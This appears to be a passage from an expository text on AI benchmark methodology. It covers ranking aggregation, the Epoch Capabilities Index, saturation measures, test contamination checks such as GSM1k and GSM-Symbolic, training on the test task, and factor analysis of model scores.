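In the invented example, all three models tie on average rank. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Adding a weak fourth model, D, can break this tie in favour of any of them, even though their own scores stay the same. If D scores 80 on the four-option questions and 10 on the other tasks, it comes between A and B on that task and pushes B and C down one rank, so A wins. If D gets its 80 on the two-option questions instead, B wins. If its only good result is 40 on written answers, C wins.

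Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. The theorem applies to any method that combines rankings when there are at least three tasks and three models. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

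- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for every possible set of task rankings.

HELM ranks models by their win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Like average rank, win rate violates the third condition. Zhang and Hardt tested 11 leaderboards that use win rates, including three from HELM. They first ranked only the top fifth of the models, then added models from the rest, chosen to disturb the order as much as possible. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one leading model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. A leaderboard could avoid this by calculating every win rate against the same group of models.

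The theorem does not cover methods that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested those differently. They imagined replacing some of a task's labels with random ones. If a share α of the labels stays intact, a model's expected score changes from s to

αs + (1 − α)p,

where p is the score on the randomly labelled items. Since p is the same for every model, the order on that task does not change, but the gaps between models shrink by the factor α. The task then has less influence on the average. In effect, the test asks how much the final ranking could change if the tasks had different weights.

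They compared this with the diversity of the tasks, which they measured by

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)).

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. Adding up a model's ranks across the tasks gives its total, and Σ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically. In the invented example, every model's total is 6, so Σ is 0 and W is 1, the maximum.

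| Suite | Models | Diversity (W) | Pairs of models that swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because changing the weights can't alter a ranking on which all the tasks agree. But Zhang and Hardt found that no existing suite had a clearly better trade-off between diversity and stable rankings than a straight line between two artificial extremes, one with identical tasks and one with random scores.

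The figures in the table are worst cases. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive combination of weights and let some tasks count for a hundredth as much as others, or less. When they kept at least half of every task's labels intact, so that no task could count more than twice as much as another, 13% of pairs still swapped on the Open LLM Leaderboard and one model moved about 45 places. The leaderboard's six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, and the analysis used only the top 100 of its thousands of models. These models probably differ little, which makes their order easier to change.

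A suite of very similar tasks can give a stable ranking that is weak evidence about other skills. With diverse tasks, the overall ranking depends more on how the tasks are weighted, so the separate task scores matter more.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An ordinary average has another limitation, because it requires every model to take the same tests. Old models have rarely taken new benchmarks, and developers stop running old benchmarks once their models do very well on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models that have taken different tests. The score of model m on benchmark b is

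score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100%. The slope α_b is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steeper when the questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

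Models with no test in common can still be compared. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, and both it and a hard benchmark have slope 1.

1. Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1.
2. Model Z scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2.
3. Z also takes the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2.
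4. Model Y takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%. Its capability is one unit above the difficulty, so it is 3.

Y is therefore two units ahead of X. This comparison depends entirely on Z's scores. If Z had seen some of the hard questions in training and scored 62% instead of 50%, the estimated difficulty of the hard benchmark would fall to 1.5 and the estimate for Y would fall to 2.5. One misleading score distorts the estimates less when there are many overlapping results.

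In practice the slopes are also unknown, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the quantities together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the researchers fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

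The published index has since changed. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. According to its *Methodology*, a newer statistical model also estimates the uncertainty of each score, and the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This scale is arbitrary and has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The same gain on the index can raise accuracy by different amounts. With a slope of 1 in the formula, one more unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73% on one benchmark but from 88% to 95% on an easier one.

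The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, and chose it for simplicity. They checked how well the formula reproduced the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the average R² was 0.71, and on those with more than 40 it was 0.81. The errors were not all random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Someone choosing a model for programming would lose this information by looking only at the index. (How far one dimension can account for benchmark scores in general is a separate question, covered later.)

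The formula also makes the hardest benchmarks look harder than they probably are. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so the scores give little information about the exact difficulty. The curve also doesn't account for guessing, which can get a model 25% on four-option questions.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without such reasoning. One of those first models, OpenAI's o1-mini, scores 137. A rise of 14 points per year from 137 would have brought the best score to about 149 by August 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, scores 150.

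The uncertainty matters for smaller differences. OpenAI's o3 has an index of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the evidence that o3 is better is weak.

### Sampling error in a suite's average

Even with fixed tasks and a fixed formula, a model's score would change somewhat with a new set of questions of the same kind. For an accuracy s on n independent items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For an equally weighted average of k tasks, it is

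SE = (1/k) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_k²).

Suppose a system scores 90% on every SuperGLUE task. If we treat every score as an accuracy and use MultiRC's 166 questions as its sample size, the standard error of the average is about 0.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about one point either way. The three smallest test sets, WSC, MultiRC and CB, account for 83% of the variance, while ReCoRD, with 10,000 items, accounts for about 0.5%. Adding questions to WSC would therefore improve the precision of the average far more than adding them to ReCoRD.

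In January 2021 the two leading systems scored 90.2 and 90.3, much closer together than this margin. But the margin for one system's score is not the right margin for a comparison, because both systems answered the same questions. Only the questions that one of them got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If b questions favour the first system and c the second, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

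√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If two models score 92% and 90% on the same 10,000 questions, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.40 points for the difference. If the first model alone is right on 400 questions and the second alone on 200, comparing their answers question by question gives a standard error of only 0.24 points. The two-point lead is clearly real by either calculation, but readers cannot do the more precise one when a leaderboard publishes only total scores.

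### Measuring saturation

Models can become too good for a test to separate them. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch's formula to explain how a benchmark's ability to separate models depends on the difficulty and number of its questions. A benchmark whose questions are similarly difficult distinguishes well between models near that level but poorly between others. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range of models with less precision, and adding questions improves precision across the range.

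The formula also shows how expensive precision becomes near the top. The number of questions needed to detect a small difference in capability is proportional to

1 / (α² s(1 − s)),

where α is the slope and s the score. Detecting the same difference takes about 13 times as many questions when the models score around 98% as when they score around 50%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated if its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark allows. They measure this with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

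SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap between the two models is small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The important choice is the value of n_eff, the effective number of test items. The standard choice is the actual number, n. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to dominate. The table compares three choices of n_eff for a test with 10,000 items on which the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth best 0.90.

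| Effective size | Standard error | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.404 | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 100 (square root) | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 (actual size) | 0.004 | 4.9 | almost 0 |

This benchmark is highly saturated under the study's standard setting. The two models differ by almost five standard errors when the actual number of items is used, which is strong evidence that the difference is real. The square root could make sense as a rough allowance for errors that do not shrink as a test grows, such as those caused by leaderboards prompting the models differently. But it is a convention rather than an estimate of those errors.

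To test how much the settings matter, Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the actual size. The benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

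### What the saturation study found

The researchers applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and BIG-Bench Hard. They took most of them from major AI developers' reports and left out BIG-bench itself because it lacked recent enough results. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index |
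|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, updated regularly) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The top five models all scored between 98 and 99% on MATH-500, which was nearly solved, but only about 79% on LiveBench. The index is high in both cases because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling and measures only how close together the models are. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench pattern stagnation, since a new kind of model might pull ahead again. Flawed questions can also keep scores below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct programs.

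At the other end of the scale, the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is 1.23 of the study's standard errors, so it would fail the study's own 95% test, which requires 1.96. If the standard error were calculated from the actual number of items, the gap would be nearly nine standard errors. These results date from when 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 led several of the leaderboards.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that predict saturation. In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The evidence for age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend across age groups was not statistically significant by itself. Repeated use by developers could explain the trend, but data from a single point in time cannot separate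 the effect of repeated use from other differences between old and new benchmarks.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If two benchmarks have the same scores but one has more items, the formula gives the larger one a smaller standard error and so a lower index. The result supports making tests larger to gain precision, but it is not independent evidence that large benchmarks stay useful for longer.

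Several supposed safeguards against saturation showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Private test sets made no detectable difference, and the researchers reject the idea that they slow saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule it out. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

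Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One of the examples Akhtar and colleagues give is BIG-Bench Hard.

### BIG-Bench Hard and its replacement

The saturation index classes BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, even though researchers have already built BIG-Bench Extra Hard to replace it. The index depends on how far apart the top five models' scores are, whereas a new benchmark is worth building when the best models have little left to gain on the old one.

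Suppose the best model scored 94% on BIG-Bench Hard's 6,511 questions and the fifth best scored 90%. The effective size would be about 81 and the index about 0.41, well below the threshold for high saturation. The benchmark would still separate the models in the top five, even though the best model could gain only six more points.

An average can also hide differences between tasks. If models are almost perfect on most of the 23 tasks but not on a few, differences in their overall scores can come from those few. Keeping only the difficult tasks might then be enough.

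The index may also be low because the leaderboard is missing the newest models. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards leave out new models. Developers have little reason to report results on a benchmark their models have nearly solved, so the leaderboard's top five may include older models with more widely spread scores. The study does not list the five scores it used for BIG-Bench Hard, so it is unclear which explanation applies. Testing five current models on all 23 tasks would show whether the benchmark can still separate them.

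## Checking whether a model has seen the test or trained for its format

Even when a benchmark separates models well, its ranking may partly reflect what was in their training data. Evaluators need to know whether a model has seen the test or trained for its format, because each kind of exposure weakens a different claim.

| What the training data contained | Example | Claim the score no longer supports |
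|---|---|---|
| The test items themselves | A test question with its answer | The model would do as well on more questions from the same collection |
| Near copies or sources of the items | The same problem with new names and wording | The model would do as well on other datasets for the same task |
| Practice on the same kind of question | Thousands of other multiple-choice questions | The model has more of the underlying ability than a model without the practice |

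Exposure to the test items themselves is the most damaging to a benchmark result. Training on near copies of the items or practising the test's format can produce a real skill, but often a narrower one than the one the benchmark is named for.

### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for text from the test. A common rule, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, flags any run of 13 words that appears in both. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) applies this rule to a public training corpus and reports matches for 98% of items in ContractNLI (an inference dataset about contracts), 69% in ANLI, 24% in WinoGrande and 10% in MMLU.

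A match between a test item and the training text may cover only a passage that both took from the same source, not the question or the answer. Higher scores on matching items are also ambiguous. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) found accuracy 3 to 10% higher on pronoun questions that resembled pretraining text, but this may be because those questions describe more familiar situations.

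Removing a benchmark's own files from the training data does not guarantee that its questions are gone, because other benchmarks may contain them too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found about 100 identical questions shared by GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and ToolQA, and about 80 shared by MMLU and the MATH dataset. Filtering can also miss exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, although the Olmo team had filtered that data. The team has since corrected the error.

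Near copies are much harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that set the same task as a test item, or a more general version of it, in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its pretraining data, using numerical representations of meaning to find candidates and a language model to judge them. Because checking so many candidates creates many chances for false alarms, a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. They found near copies for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. None of the standard filters they tried, including the 13-word rule, removed more than 6.5% of the near copies.

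They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR, one of the benchmarks, consists of reasoning problems set in stories such as murder mysteries.

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR, copied half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
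| Near copies | 85.8 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Exact copies of MBPP items helped mostly on those same items, which looks like memorisation. On MuSR the two halves improved equally, so the model had learned something that applied to new MuSR items. Its score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence that the skill did not transfer, because guessing would be expected to score 24%. Near copies of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

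In a more realistic experiment, the researchers put four near copies of each of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 ordinary training examples. They based this rate per item on what they had found for MBPP. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR items than versions trained without the copies. The copies made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, so the models also got a lot of practice on MuSR-style problems.

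Some developers now combine several methods of searching for test items in training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is practical for a small set of tasks but takes far more computation for a whole pretraining corpus.

### Checks without the training data

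Benchmark makers can put a unique random string in every test file, as in BIG-bench. Developers can then filter documents containing the string out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model completes the string from its first few characters. If it does, the model almost certainly saw a document containing the string, though not necessarily the test questions. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the test, because a model may not memorise a string it has seen, and people who copy a question to a forum rarely copy the string too.

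Another check uses the order of the items. In many datasets the order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than other orders. A tester can compare the probability the model gives to the file in its published order with the probabilities for 99 random orders. An unexposed model would have a 1 in 100 chance of giving the published order the highest probability. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it misses a model that saw the items one at a time or in another order.

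Evaluators can also write new items after the model's training cutoff. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) gives LiveBench, which draws on recent sources, as an example. The model cannot have seen these exact items if the stated cutoff is correct and it cannot search the web. However, a new item can still reword an old problem, and new items can be easier or harder than the old ones, as with the inference pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote from recent Wikipedia text. A parallel test tries to keep the difficulty the same by matching the new items closely to the old ones.

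### GSM1k

OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021. A typical question is how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a parallel test, GSM1k, with 1,205 new problems.

People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number. The researchers requested problems of each length in the same proportions as in GSM8K, estimating the number of steps from the calculations marked in its solutions. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer, and 1,375 of those also passed an audit. The researchers then discarded 170 so that the answers would be about as large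 as those in GSM8K.

They tested the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both. This is a weak check, because such models solve very few problems of this kind.

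The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, whatever their size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did better on GSM1k. For a model that scores around 75%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two tests is about 3.4 points, so a consistent pattern across a family is better evidence than one small gap.

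A model whose score dropped could still have learned more than memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had removed the old problems from the training data only for its largest model, and inferred that a strong enough model can learn to solve new problems even if it has also seen the old ones.

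To look for memorisation, they measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test set:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎),

where c is the number of characters and each term is the log-probability of a token given the text before it. Models that found the text more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract labels the same number a squared correlation.) There were notable exceptions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K examples in their training data and almost no drop, while Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it found the test text relatively improbable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have leaked GSM8K's reasoning steps without the questions. Developers could also have caused drops by choosing among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

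A small gap between a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is evidence against memorisation of test items, but not against other kinds of exposure. Near copies of MuSR items raised scores on both halves of MuSR. Near copies of GSM8K items, or practice on short arithmetic problems, could similarly raise scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

### Changing the questions: GSM-Symbolic

Researchers can also alter existing questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They added conditions to the templates to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

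Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered contamination a possible cause and argued more broadly that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

They also stressed how much scores varied between sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But a score from 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The variation shows that models can solve one version of a problem and fail another, but its size is not surprising.

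Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical model that allows each template its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. The altered questions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Długosz and colleagues measured this by

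γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

summed over the whole numbers in a question. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 has a γ of 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has a γ of 5.4. Accounting for γ removed the significant change in half of the eight models. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

With only 100 templates, a model could have a real drop that is not statistically significant. The drops in 21 of 25 models are not independent evidence, however, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than the new versions, perhaps because they used smaller numbers, most models would show a drop.

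Accuracy dropped most, by up to 65 points, on a further test called GSM-NoOp, which adds a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original NoOp questions were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting details for 945 questions. On all 945, accuracy fell by close to the original amounts. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose added details it judged irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had later been confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. On the 117 questions, the three models lost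 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

The result suggests that ambiguous questions caused much of the original drop. It also removes the best reason to think that current models fail whenever a problem contains an irrelevant detail. But the filter was a language model, so it may have rejected irrelevant details that tend to mislead models. When Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant.

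### Giving every model the same practice

None of these tests measures the effect of practice on the same kind of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured it by giving every model more practice. They tested 56 base models, which have pretraining but no separate tuning for chat, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers had begun to report adding instructions and question-answering material to pretraining. The researchers fitted

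A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C the computation used in pretraining, cₑ the level at which scores start to rise above r, the score from guessing, and α how quickly they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead for the same amount of computation.

Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point, mainly because the older models improved much more.

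Rankings of model families changed too. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia at the same amount of computation, and Pythia models of every size scored at chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. As a check, the researchers gave only some of the older models practice, which created leads of 9 and 22 points. Training both groups further removed those leads.

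Memorised test items probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU, because the lead depended on the question format. When the researchers scored each MMLU answer separately instead of listing the options in the prompt, the lead almost disappeared. On HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions), the newer models had no significant lead when answers were scored separately, as is usual for those tests, but led by 11 to 12 points when the options were listed. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

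The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because an older model trained on 600,000 worked examples can learn a good deal of arithmetic reasoning as well as the format. Equal scores afterwards show that the older models could catch up with this training, but not that the newer models had lacked real skill beforehand. The comparison also holds pretraining computation constant, so it does not imply that the best newer models were no better than the best older ones.

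Practice also affected the sudden jumps in ability that some benchmarks show as models grow. MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model without practice, but at about the scale of its 410-million-parameter model after 64,000 practice examples.

### Cheating or learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can effectively detect or ban training models for a test. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

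Whether training on a test's type of question counts as learning depends on what the score is meant to show. A firm that needs a model to solve short arithmetic problems has no reason to object if the model was trained on thousands of them. But that training makes the score poor evidence of general reasoning, and an unfair basis for claiming that one model is better suited to further training than another. The case for calling it learning is weaker with multiple-choice questions, because few people want a model to choose between four labelled options.

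Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the view that developers should include all common tasks in the training data, so that a model is rarely given an unfamiliar one. They consider this a reasonable goal, but want developers to say openly that tests of such a model no longer use unseen material. They also recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If practice or near copies of test items raise only the main score, the skill is probably narrow.

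### Word overlap

A weaker form of exposure is training on text with a similar vocabulary to the test. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters on different web corpora, and measured how well each corpus matched a benchmark's word frequencies:

H = −Σ P_test(w) log P_train(w).

P_test(w) and P_train(w) are word w's shares of the benchmark and the training corpus. A lower H means a closer match between the two. The scores below are for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

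| Training corpus | ARC Easy: H | ARC Easy: score | HellaSwag: H | HellaSwag: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) | 11.19 | 65.9 | 11.20 | 40.2 |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 11.55 | 63.2 | 11.06 | 40.8 |
| C4 (an older web corpus) | 11.65 | 54.6 | 11.04 | 41.3 |

The best corpus for ARC Easy was the worst for HellaSwag, as the word frequencies predicted, so one corpus being better overall cannot explain the pattern. With the largest models, the ranking of the three corpora by H matched their ranking by score on all eight benchmarks for which Chung and Kim plot results. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter models scored from 23 to 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so their order on that test is weak evidence.

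Chung and Kim conclude that many benchmarks are close to the training data, and that scores often reflect this similarity more than abstract generalisation. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. A corpus that uses the vocabulary of school science also contains more school science, so models trained on it may score higher because they learned relevant facts. Separating the effect of familiar vocabulary from that of relevant facts would require changing the word frequencies while keeping the information the same. Chung and Kim suggest adding artificial text with words that are common in a benchmark but rare in the corpus, though they have not tested this.

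The measure also ignores word order. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" have identical word frequencies, yet neither entails the other. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the corpus that matched most closely gave the worst score, 61% against about 80% for the other two. Word overlap did not explain scores on a mathematics test or in languages other than English. H does not measure difficulty, since it is similar for ARC Easy and the harder ARC Challenge.

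Word overlap does not show that models cannot reason. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models without examples of the output. The rules often required unusual combinations of words, so imitating common text would lead to wrong answers. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely, and the models still tended towards ordinary wording. A model can follow new rules in one task and still owe part of its score on a familiar benchmark to training on similar text.

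## Measuring how far benchmarks share a common factor

More training text or more practice questions can raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this tendency to give each model a single score. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study intelligence tests, measures how strong the tendency is by looking for a few dimensions, or factors, that account for the correlations among many tests. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation.

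### Factor analysis with five models

The scores in this table are invented. Two of the benchmarks test mathematics and two test reading.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 26 | 42 | 34 |
| B | 48 | 52 | 32 | 36 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 46 | 54 |
| D | 48 | 52 | 64 | 68 |
| E | 74 | 66 | 66 | 58 |

The analysis starts by correlating every pair of columns across the models:

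r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Every column here has a mean of 50 and squared deviations that sum to 856. For algebra and geometry, the products of the deviations sum to 744, so r is 744/856, or 0.87.

| | Geometry | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Geometry | | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Summaries | | | 0.87 |

All six correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. A model with one factor explains them by

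z = λg + e,

where z is a model's standardised score on a benchmark, g is its position on the factor and e is whatever is specific to that benchmark. The loading λ is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In this example the best fit gives every benchmark a loading of 0.81, so the factor accounts for 0.81², or 66%, of the variance. It also predicts a correlation of 0.66 for every pair, which is too low within a subject and too high between subjects.

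Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. It does not set aside the variance specific to each benchmark, so its first component accounts for more of the total, 75% in this example. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

The last step is to decide how many dimensions to keep. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the variance it accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variance. The four eigenvalues here are 2.99, 0.75, 0.26 and 0. The Kaiser rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis keeps those with eigenvalues larger than the ones from random tables of the same size. The Kaiser rule therefore keeps one dimension here, although the second component clearly separates mathematics from reading. So when a study keeps one factor, there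 may be other dimensions too small for the rule to count. Parallel analysis can detect weaker dimensions when there are more models, because chance patterns are smaller in large samples.

### One factor or several

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with the usual average of 0.45 to 0.50 among human cognitive tests. The difference may be partly because models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, which makes their scores more precise. The average correlation was lower, at 0.63, among the six shortest tests.

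The 12 tests are also less varied than they sound, because nine consist of MMLU questions. Three of these, which cover various kinds of knowledge, correlate with each other at 0.98 to 0.99 and are almost the same measurement. The lowest correlation, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. The average model scored only 31 to 33% on those sets, where guessing gives 25%, so many models may have been guessing. That would weaken the correlation even if both sets measured the same ability.

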